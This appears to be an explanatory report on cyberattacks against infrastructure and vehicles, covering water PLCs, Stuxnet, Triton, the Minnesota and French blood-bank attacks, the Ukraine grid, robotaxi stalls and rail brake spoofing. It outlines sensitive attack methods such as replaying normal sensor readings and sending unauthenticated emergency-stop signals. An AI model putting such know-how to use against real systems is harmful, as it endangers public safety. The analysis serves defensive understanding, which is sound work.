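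Unit 42 found that the group had spent 18 months preparing servers for the campaign. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group probably connected to the controllers with standard engineering software, so its traffic could resemble authorised work, such as an engineer updating a program. This might also mislead a security analyst watching the network rather than the process.

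The Unit 42 research relies on CISA's reporting for what happened to the safety logic, so it does not independently confirm it. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) also points out that Unit 42 does not report that any water became unsafe. The strongest evidence is therefore still the agencies' analysis of one victim's project file.

Attackers who hit water utilities in at least seven states from late July, including in a coordinated attack in Minnesota, instead locked operators out of their equipment. Staff tend to notice such lockouts quickly. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency did not attribute those incidents to any country or group.

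### Stuxnet: normal readings from failing centrifuges

The best-known case of a falsified display is Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The attack is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

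Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control security, distinguished two versions of Stuxnet in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The earlier one interfered with a system that protected groups of centrifuges when individual machines failed. The malware closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and put extra stress on their rotors. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop. Both the operators and the plant's control program received these old readings, so neither had any sign of the rising pressure.

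The later version changed the speed of the centrifuges. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec worked out the sequence in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The malware raised the frequency of the motors' power supply by about a third for 15 minutes, then returned it to normal. Nearly a month later, it cut the frequency almost to zero for 50 minutes before restoring it. The motors' drives carried out the commands because they came from the usual controller.

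Operators could see that centrifuges were breaking but not why. Langner notes that staff in the hall might have heard the large change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection. Iran apparently came to doubt its instruments. Sanger (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that Iran had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. Like the independent gauge in the vessel example, these improvised observers provided a way to check the instruments.

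How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Stuxnet was a plausible explanation, but this centrifuge model also broke down often without any attack, so the malware may have destroyed fewer. Iran's president conceded in November 2010 that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

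The attackers themselves seem to have limited the harm. Langner argues that they could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, because sudden destruction would have revealed the sabotage. If he is right, the lack of reported injuries reflects the attackers' aims and is little evidence of how well the plant was protected. The attack also shows that false readings can defeat human oversight for months, even when a slow process gives staff plenty of time to intervene, because they don't know they need to.

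### Triton: an attack on the safety system

An earlier version of Stuxnet had already interfered with a protection system. In 2017, attackers used malware that researchers named Triton or Trisis to target the safety instrumented system of a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The safety controllers accepted new code over the network, partly because someone had left their physical mode switch in a position that allowed programming. But the code did not work as the attackers presumably intended. FireEye, the security company that investigated the incident, explained in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017) that redundant processors inside a safety controller compare their programs. When this comparison failed, the controllers went to their safe state and the process shut down automatically, without any operator having to recognise an attack.

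People had an earlier chance to recognise the attack, because the plant had already tripped in June 2017, two months before the August shutdown that led to the discovery. The automatic response protected the plant both times. After the first shutdown, however, staff and the equipment's manufacturer did not identify an attack, and the plant restarted with the attackers still inside its network, according to the E&E News article *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (Sobczak, 2019). A trip caused by faulty malware looks much the same as one caused by a faulty part, and faulty parts are far more common.

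The attackers' aim is still disputed. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that they shut down the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Its main argument was that they could already have stopped the plant through the ordinary control system, so they had little reason to go on to the safety system if they only wanted a shutdown. US prosecutors took a similar view in an indictment made public in 2022, which accused an employee of a Russian state research institute of helping to install malware designed to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal.

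The attackers may instead have wanted shutdowns, which are expensive and can be hard to explain, and the plant did suffer two. FireEye's point about easier methods counts against this explanation, although an attacker might prefer a shutdown that looks like a failure of the safety equipment. Or the attackers may have been testing a capability for later use, without having decided whether to cause an explosion, a release of toxic gas or nothing at all.

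Investigators recovered the tool that gave the attackers control of the safety controllers, but no public evidence shows what they planned to do next. Dragos, another security company that analysed the malware, cautioned in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that a compromised safety system does not by itself make a plant unsafe. In the vessel example, disabling only the safety instrumented system raises the frequency of accidents from ordinary faults a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000 a year, but an attacker who wanted an explosion on a particular day would also have to disturb the process and get past the relief valve.

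The attackers' most likely aim seems to have been to prepare for physical damage, mainly because their choice of target is hard to explain otherwise. It is less certain that they had decided to hurt anyone.

### Absent oversight and defeated oversight

Of the four cases, only the French attack caused substantial harm where people were absent. The attackers were partly responsible for that absence, since technicians would normally have received an alarm. A person in each shop would probably have noticed the heat and could have cut the power, which might have prevented most of the spoilage, but that person would also have been in the building during the fires.

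In both the American controller case and Stuxnet, false or missing information defeated human oversight. More operators in the same control rooms would have helped little, because they would have looked at the same displays and waited for the same alarms that never sounded. Staff needed a source of information outside the compromised equipment, such as the observers with radios at Natanz. The evidence of actual damage is stronger for Stuxnet, but the American case is more recent and shows how little an attacker may need to change.

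The Triton attack doesn't fit either case well. People were present and misread the first shutdown, but an automatic check had triggered it without needing anyone's judgement. This favours automation, although the plant may have escaped because of a mistake in the malware. A more competent version might have passed the check, leaving the operators to rely on a safety system that no longer protected them.

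## When have operators limited an attack by taking manual control?

Staff have sometimes noticed an attack in time and kept a service going with equipment the attackers could not reach. Water operators in Minnesota and blood service staff in France did this in 2026, as did Ukrainian electricity crews in 2015. A fourth well-known case, at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021, may not have been an attack.

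### Minnesota, July 2026: water systems run by hand

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with control technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, said most confirmed cases involved technology for monitoring and controlling equipment remotely (quoted in WTOP News, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers*, 2026).

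Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, has described the most serious disruption of any of the Minnesota cities. The attackers shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. The city told CBS News that staff noticed the well malfunctioning before they received an automated alert (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes.

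The city's water tower typically holds a two-day supply, so the repair took about 3% of the time a full tower would have lasted. Braham still asked residents to limit their water use for a few hours. The timing condition was easy to meet in this case, because staff would probably still have had time to fix the problem if they hadn't noticed it until that evening.

Braham's outage was almost certainly on Monday 27 July. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) quotes statements that the city issued that day during the outage, which started at about 9:30 a.m. The date also matches the state's dates for the wider attack. WaterWorld puts the outage on 13 July.

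Other cities switched to manual operation. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill (ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026)). Crews ran the system by hand, and communications were working again by Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul's staff found the problem early on Monday and kept water and sewage services running without interruption. Maple Plain did the same, although it declared a local state of emergency.

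The state's figure of 30 "impacted" systems counts every system where investigators found malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost service, as FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains. Minnesota IT Services told The Hacker News that it was still working out how many systems had operational disruptions. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* reports that no city had asked residents to change their water use, which conflicts with Braham's request. The agency itself said only that it knew of no active requests on 28 July, the day after Braham withdrew its request.

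US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible, several US officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). CBS News' sources cautioned that this assessment could change and that investigators were also considering whether someone else had posed as Iranian. When France accused Iran in November of sabotaging supermarket refrigerators, the US government had not officially blamed anyone for the summer's attacks on water plants, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

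Some utilities elsewhere fared worse. The FBI and EPA's alert of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reports that attacks in at least seven states had effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA reported the same day that attacks of this kind had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". It later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). So manual control did not prevent every harmful effect, even though the attackers mostly just locked staff out.

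Manual operation also takes labour. After the attack, Braham disconnected its plant from the internet, so staff now must go there in person to make any change. Its public works department has two people, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Staffing the plant around the clock would require each of them to work 84 hours a week.

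### France, November 2026: blood products in warming cold rooms

On the night of 1 November 2026, attackers changed the settings of cold rooms at three regional sites of the Établissement français du sang (EFS), the French blood service. They got in through remote monitoring software for refrigeration equipment from the supplier Coolworld. The rooms held donor samples and frozen plasma, some of it for transfusion and some for making medicines.

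The newspaper Le Canard enchaîné reported that the attackers had programmed rooms meant to stay at −30°C to reach 110°C. Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français* makes clear that 110°C was the setpoint they sent, and no room is known to have reached it.

Alarms gave staff the chance to intervene. An on-call technician saw the temperatures rising during the night, and the EFS's deputy director, Sophie Le Cam, credited the quick response to monitoring systems independent of the supplier (Boursorama's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*). Staff regained control of some units and shut down others. The service's round-the-clock staff moved blood products to unconnected refrigerators, a spokesperson said in *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026).

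This is close to a fully independent alarm layer, because the attackers controlled neither the alarms nor the refrigerators that staff used to save the stock. If the only temperature readings had come through the supplier's software, the technician might have seen nothing unusual. If every refrigerator had been on the same system, staff would have known the plasma was warming but might have had nowhere to move it.

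The EFS says it lost no blood products and that collection and distribution continued normally. It supplies about 1,900 healthcare facilities (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack hits French blood banks*, 2026), so it had good reason to reassure the public. According to Le Canard enchaîné, the EFS first mentioned only samples kept for health monitoring and later acknowledged that plasma for transfusion was also at risk. The health ministry supports the EFS's account of the outcome, but neither has published the time of the first alarm or the highest temperature. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how narrowly staff saved the plasma.

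### Ukraine, December 2015: power restored by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, according to the US government alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (ICS-CERT, 2016). A customer is a household or business with its own connection, so the number of people affected was higher. The attackers opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the grid, at three regional distribution companies within about half an hour of each other.

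Kim Zetter's Wired article *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016) describes the attack as seen from one of the control rooms. An operator watched the cursor move across the screen and open breakers. He tried to take back control, but the attackers had locked him out. They also disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, cut the backup power at two of the control centres, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages.

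Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The power came back after one to six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate some breakers on site.

Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that manual control changed the outcome. The breakers opened in the attack would not have closed by themselves, and operators could no longer close them remotely. Without crews at the substations to close them by hand, many customers would probably have had no electricity until engineers repaired or replaced the damaged equipment, which could have taken days or weeks in midwinter.

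The crews could do this because the breakers still had working manual controls. Zetter reported that many control systems in the US grid had no manual backup, so the same attack there might have caused a longer outage even though the equipment was more modern.

Attackers may also have tried to make manual recovery dangerous. In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour before staff restored it by hand. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE: Reassessing the 2016 Ukraine Electric Power Event as a Protection-Focused Attack* (2019) that the attackers had also tried to disable relays that protect grid equipment from dangerous currents. If that had worked, crews who hurried to reconnect the lines could have damaged equipment or endangered themselves. The attempt failed, and Slowik inferred its purpose from the malware. If he is right,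 staff should check the protective equipment before they restore power, even if that prolongs the outage.

### Oldsmar, February 2021: a reversed setpoint, but perhaps no attacker

On 5 February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people, reportedly saw the cursor on his screen move by itself and raise the setpoint for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Water plants use small amounts of this chemical, also known as lye, to make water less acidic, but high concentrations can burn skin and the digestive tract. The operator immediately restored the normal value. Three days later, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water.

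Even in the sheriff's account, the plant had protections besides the operator. Gualtieri said the treated water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach homes, and that other checks would have detected the change in acidity first. If the alarms worked, an operator who missed the moving cursor would still have had about a day to respond to one.

Two years later, Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident, as CyberScoop reported in *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* (2023).

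Braithwaite also suggested that the employee praised for catching the mistake was the one who had made it. In a layer of protection analysis, that employee would not count as an independent safeguard. The Oldsmar incident is therefore poor evidence that operators can stop an attacker, though it does show that a control system could accept a setpoint 111 times too high.

### How much did people contribute?

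Comparing these cases with the French supermarkets does not show that human control made the difference, because the sites also differed in other ways. The EFS had independent alarms, spare refrigerators and three affected sites, while about 700 supermarkets were affected and their alerts had been silenced. A technician was probably necessary to save the plasma, but without the alarm the technician might have done no better than the people responsible for the shops.

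In Minnesota, some of the water would have kept flowing without staff intervening. Plymouth lost communications with its equipment, but local controllers can usually keep working without the link. According to the FBI and EPA, how badly an attack affected a utility depended on whether the controller operated equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. They do not say how much each factor mattered.

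Suppose attackers hit 30 water systems, and at 20 of them the controllers only reported readings. Those 20 would have kept supplying water even if no one had run the pumps by hand. If staff kept the water running at the other 10 by taking manual control, crediting manual control for all 30 would triple its apparent benefit.

Whether staff take manual control also depends on what the attackers are trying to do. Lockouts and power cuts are obvious, so staff know to take over. But the attackers who altered safety logic in US controllers earlier in 2026 left the equipment apparently working normally. The Minnesota accounts give no sign that anyone tried to overdose the water or falsify its quality readings, so the successful response there is weak evidence of how staff would cope with a hidden change.

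The public accounts may also be a skewed sample. Only four of the Minnesota cities had described their experience by the end of July, and cities that coped well have more reason to speak than those that did not. The FBI and EPA did not name the utilities that had flooding or lost pressure. A fairer test would compare utilities that had the same controllers and suffered the same attack but differed in how well they had practised manual operation. Federal investigators may have the data for this comparison, but they have not published one.

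### Can automated plants still run by hand?

Plants can gradually lose the ability to operate manually without anyone deciding to give it up. An owner might remove hand-operated valves that nobody uses, or leave posts empty because the automation works well. In the SANS survey of 696 practitioners mentioned earlier, only 15% said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The other 45% evidently thought they could do so only partly or not at all.

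Forty-eight hours would have been enough for Braham, which needed 90 minutes, and for Plymouth, which restored communications the day after it reported the problem, but far too little for the Ukrainian companies. The longest shutdown reported in the survey lasted a year.

Manual operation often depends on a few people. In the same survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two key individuals would delay or seriously endanger their security and incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Testing recovery plans seems to help. Of the organisations that do so at least once a year and include control systems, 46% could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Some of that gap probably reflects money and staffing, since a utility that can afford regular exercises can often afford spare equipment too.

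Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share of survey respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13% in a year. These percentages probably cover only the organisations that had an incident, which made up 34% of the sample, or about 237 of 696. Incidents reportedly caused downtime for 72% of respondents, which is impossible if that figure and the 34% both cover the whole sample. Thirteen percent of 237 is about 31 organisations, or 4% of the sample. An effect on safety can also be much less serious than an injury.

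Staff who run a plant by hand have to coordinate by phone or radio, which attackers can also exploit. In the separate SANS survey on AI threats, one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted attempts to deceive site personnel. Help Net Security reports that plants often approve changes in the field once somebody recognises the caller's voice, and that cloning tools now need less recorded speech to make a convincing copy. An attacker using a supervisor's cloned voice could ask a crew to open the wrong valve without accessing the control system.

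### CI Fortify: preparing to disconnect

Governments have started to ask owners to prepare for long periods without outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) launched its CI Fortify programme in October 2025. The programme's goals are for operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital systems from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely if an attack compromises them.

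On 28 July 2026, the day after the Minnesota attacks, the agency and its partners, including CISA, the FBI, and the British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, published detailed advice on the first goal. The programme was already nine months old, so the advice was not simply a response to the attacks.

Under the advice, owners first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. They then identify customers who depend on it, such as hospitals or military bases, and decide how much water or power those customers need. Next, they find every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, and build points where they can cut each one. Finally, they write an isolation plan, test it on all the vital systems together and keep a paper copy.

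An owner can cut connections in stages. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a fictional electricity company first blocks access for remote staff, then remote access from its own premises. If the threat grows, it cuts the links between its control systems and its other networks, then cuts the less important links to other operators' control systems, and finally isolates the vital systems completely.

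An isolated plant can still run automatically. The controller at the drinking-water tank, for example, could still run the pump, and staff would have to take over only the tasks that relied on the broken connection, such as sending new setpoints from the control centre or passing readings to another utility. A plant that could not run by hand for 48 hours might therefore manage three months of isolation, provided its local automation was trustworthy. If an attacker had already altered the controller, disconnecting it would leave the altered code running, so the programme also asks owners to keep offline backups and practise rebuilding their systems.

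Isolation has risks of its own. Systems can miss security updates, and staff have to carry files in on USB drives and other removable media, which may be infected. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% the year before.

The advice also recommends strong encryption on the links that organisations with widely scattered sites have to keep, since complete isolation may not be practical for them. With such links down, a single crew covering Plymouth's two towers and 14 lift stations would take eight hours to complete one round if each site needed half an hour, including travel. A lift station that overflowed after three hours without attention would need either more crews or a local controller that still worked.

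## What can an attack do to automated cars, trains, ships and aircraft?

The water and electricity crews who took over by hand had hours to do it, but people in a vehicle may have only seconds and cannot walk away from it. How badly an attack can hurt them depends largely on whether the vehicle can stop safely and whether someone aboard can take control.

| Vehicle | Is it safe to stop? | Who can take over? |
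|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver | Usually, once it is out of the traffic lane | The driver |
| Driverless taxi | Usually for the passenger, less so for people it blocks | Nobody aboard; staff elsewhere can advise |
| Train | Usually, if the signals keep other trains away | The driver, where there is one |
| Ship | In open water, but not close to a bridge or the shore | The crew |
| Airliner | No, it has to reach a runway first | The pilots |

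Researchers have demonstrated that they could interfere dangerously with a car on a public road. In the real attacks described here, intruders mostly stopped vehicles, disrupted communications or gave false positions. All the deaths described here came from accidents.

### The Jeep Cherokee demonstration

In July 2015, the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee from ten miles away while the Wired reporter Andy Greenberg was driving it. They began with the air conditioning, entertainment system and windscreen wipers, then cut the transmission so that the car slowly came to a halt, according to ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015). This happened on a highway among other drivers who, unlike Greenberg, had not volunteered (Fortune, 2015).

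Greenberg lost the use of the accelerator but could still steer. By his account, he rolled down an exit ramp and got the transmission working again by switching the ignition off and on. The researchers later also disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch (Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*). They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) therefore claimed physical control of only "some aspects of the vehicle".

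Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles because of the research, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). These vehicles needed a repair, but nobody showed that an attacker could have commanded them all at once. Miller and Valasek estimated that about 471,000 vulnerable vehicles were on the road.

In the demonstration, Greenberg noticed the fault, chose the exit ramp and restarted the car. A driverless car would have to do all of this with its own computers, which might be the ones under attack. An attentive driver can intervene in ways that a passenger in the back seat cannot, but having someone at the wheel doesn't guarantee a rescue. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver aboard.

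### Remote assistance

Operators of driverless taxis partly replace the driver with remote assistance, in which remote staff advise or authorise a vehicle but do not drive it continuously. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, described its system to a US senator in February 2026. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends staff a request, usually gets advice within seconds, and can reject the advice. Staff do not watch the cars for trouble. A separate US team can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 3 km/h, but had never done so outside training (Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

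This arrangement has some security advantages, because an intruder who took over an assistant's screen could not directly steer the car into a wall, and the car might reject a dangerous suggestion. But the assistant is a weak safeguard against an attack on the car itself. If false sensor data makes the road appear clear, nothing prompts the car to request help, and nobody is watching for the mistake.

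Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time. Its fleet had about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), so there was roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If every car sends one request an hour, at different times, 50 requests arrive each minute and the assistants are idle more than half the time. If 1,000 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits more than seven minutes for an answer and may need help again after driving one block.

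### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when an accidental fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. The incident shows what an attacker might achieve by confusing many cars at once.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed responses. The cars waited in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed. This could have cut some cars off from help, but Waymo attributes the delays mainly to the number of requests.

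*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts give a similar figure as the number of cars, but one car can stop several times. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there was fewer than one stoppage for every four crossings, even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal. The automation handled most crossings without trouble, but there were still enough stoppages to overwhelm the people supporting it.

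Stopping was probably safe for most passengers, but less safe for people who needed an ambulance. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). That may be consistent with the authority's count of at least three such vehicles. A 40-minute delay can kill a patient, but no public account gives the condition of the person waiting for that ambulance.

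Clearing the cars also depended on people who were hard to reach. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

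Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed the company's management for lacking the capacity to help so many cars at once and for not suspending the service earlier. His view is persuasive because each car did roughly what its designers intended. It is sensible for one car to request help when its software is uncertain, but the same event may cause hundreds of cars to request help.

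Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars at dark junctions don't have to request help. This should prevent the same backlog. But Waymo has to protect this system well because, like the server in the infusion pump example, it can direct many devices at once. Waymo hasn't said publicly what checks the cars make before they follow such an instruction. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports further concern after traffic jams on 4 July.

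### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan?

An attacker who could disable ordinary connected cars, not only robotaxis, might stop far more vehicles. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues modelled what would happen if many cars stopped at the same moment. They first simulated traffic on a straight three-lane road, stopped a random selection of cars and let the others try to drive around them. The number of cars they stopped ranged from a few to all of them, and traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the simulations.

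The reason is geometric. Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because another car cannot fit between them. Take a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stalled cars in each lane. Any given pair, one from each lane, has about a 2.8% chance of being that close. There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one of them blocks the road is

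1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 ≈ 0.64

or roughly the 60% that Vivek and colleagues report. Six cars per kilometre in each lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. A third lane helps a lot, because three cars then have to line up. The same formula gives about 15% for a three-lane road.

The researchers then used the formula to estimate each Manhattan street's probability of being blocked from its length and number of lanes. They closed streets at random with those probabilities and checked which junctions could still reach each other. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre per lane, the network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. That density equals about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the cars present in moderate traffic.

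At that time, each of the four largest manufacturers had made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, disabling all of one manufacturer's cars during rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the road network, and disabling two manufacturers' cars would have more than a 95% chance. If the cars instead used 20 separate communication networks, an attack on any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of doing so.

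These results depend on the strong assumptions that the attack succeeds on every targeted car, that the cars are spread at random, and that each stops dead in its lane. In practice, drivers could often coast to the kerb, as Greenberg coasted to the exit, or push a small car out of the way. An ambulance can sometimes use the pavement or the opposite lane. The model is more realistic for driverless cars, which have nobody to move them. But Waymo's whole national fleet is about 3,000 cars, only slightly more than the 2,500 stalled cars that left more than 95% of Manhattan's street links open in the model.

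The San Francisco incident also suggests that the threshold is a poor guide to when people are in danger. The stalled taxis came nowhere near cutting the city into pieces, but they held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Vivek and colleagues recognise that smaller attacks can do serious damage. In one of their simulations, 2,500 cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in a single neighbourhood. Traffic queuing behind the stalled cars would add to the delays.

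### Trains: an emergency stop that anyone could send

It is easier to protect a train by stopping it, since signals normally keep other trains off its stretch of track. Railways have therefore made it easy to stop trains in an emergency. In August 2023, people in Poland abused this by broadcasting false emergency-stop signals over the railway's radio system. They stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin on the first night and disrupted traffic elsewhere over the following days. The trains braked because the old analogue system did not check who had sent the signal.

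This real attack halted trains with drivers aboard, who could do little except wait for permission to continue. The national rail operator reported no danger to passengers and restored traffic within hours. Polish media reported that some of the broadcasts included the Russian anthem, but the police arrested two Polish men, so the broadcasts alone are weak evidence of who was responsible.

American freight trains have a related weakness. A device on the last wagon reports brake pressure to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear on the driver's command. This shortens the stopping distance of a train that may be more than two kilometres long. In July 2025, CISA disclosed that the radio link does not properly authenticate these commands, so an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The agency knew of no attack that had exploited the weakness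 and said one would require access to the rail line and specialised equipment.

The researcher Neil Smith reported the weakness in the braking system in 2012. The industry plans to start replacing the equipment, roughly 70,000 devices, in 2026. Railways can't just program trains to ignore unexpected brake commands, because a genuine emergency command is also unexpected.

Stopping a train suddenly can be dangerous. Standing passengers can fall, and uneven braking can push the wagons of a long freight train together hard enough to derail it. A stopped train can also block a level crossing and delay ambulances, as a stalled taxi can.

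A vehicle that stops automatically can stop in a dangerous place. In 2000, a fire broke out on a funicular train in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria, and burned through a hydraulic line. The loss of pressure applied the brakes automatically, as the designers had intended. The burning train would have been safer outside, but it stopped inside the tunnel, and 155 people died.

The signalling system also has to detect stopped trains. In Washington in 2009, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stationary metro train, so the automatic control system let the next train speed up towards it. The second train's operator applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent a collision that killed nine people. This was an accident, but it shows why an attack that stopped one train and hid it from the signalling system would be far more dangerous than the Polish broadcasts. There is no public evidence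 that anyone has carried out such an attack.

### Los Angeles: a hacked transit agency whose trains kept running

The March 2026 attack on LA Metro, the Los Angeles transit agency, appears to have been less dangerous than it sounds. The agency discovered unauthorised activity on 16 March and limited employees' access to many administrative systems. Its trains, buses and safety systems kept running, according to its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Metro confirms it was hacked* (2026). Staff had to check about 1,400 servers individually before reconnecting them.

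Local media reported that at least some arrival screens failed and that passengers could not add money to their fare cards. A group calling itself Ababil of Minab claimed to have destroyed a lot of data, and Gambit Security, an Israeli company, said that evidence on a server linked the theft of at least 700 gigabytes of files to Iran (The Straits Times' *Iranian hackers responsible for Los Angeles transit system breach, Israeli researchers say*). The agency declined to speculate about who was responsible.

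The intrusion is well established, and Iran's role is plausible but unconfirmed. There is no public evidence that anyone reached the equipment that controls trains, so the intrusion should not be counted as an attack on automated trains.

### Ships bound for the United States

The 2026 attacks on ships are harder to assess, because officials have confirmed much less than unnamed sources and Iranian media have claimed. The best-documented case is the supertanker VL Prosperity. Coast Guard personnel and FBI agents boarded it on 21 August while it was sailing to Texas, and stayed for four days. Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who heads the Coast Guard's cyber command, confirmed that investigators found malicious activity but no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate (CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*).

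Iran's Mehr News Agency made a much more serious claim, citing an unnamed crew member. It said that on 7 August hackers had reduced the flow of engine coolant, increased the engine's speed and interfered with the fuel system. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, found the technical details very realistic, but anyone who knew such ships well could have written them. The boarding doesn't show whether the claim is true either, because a ship that was safe on 21 August could have been in trouble two weeks earlier.

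In October, unnamed US officials said investigators had found evidence that hackers temporarily accessed the ship's propulsion system. Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* says it was unclear what the hackers could have controlled. Such access would support part of the Iranian account, but someone who can see an engine's readings cannot necessarily change its speed.

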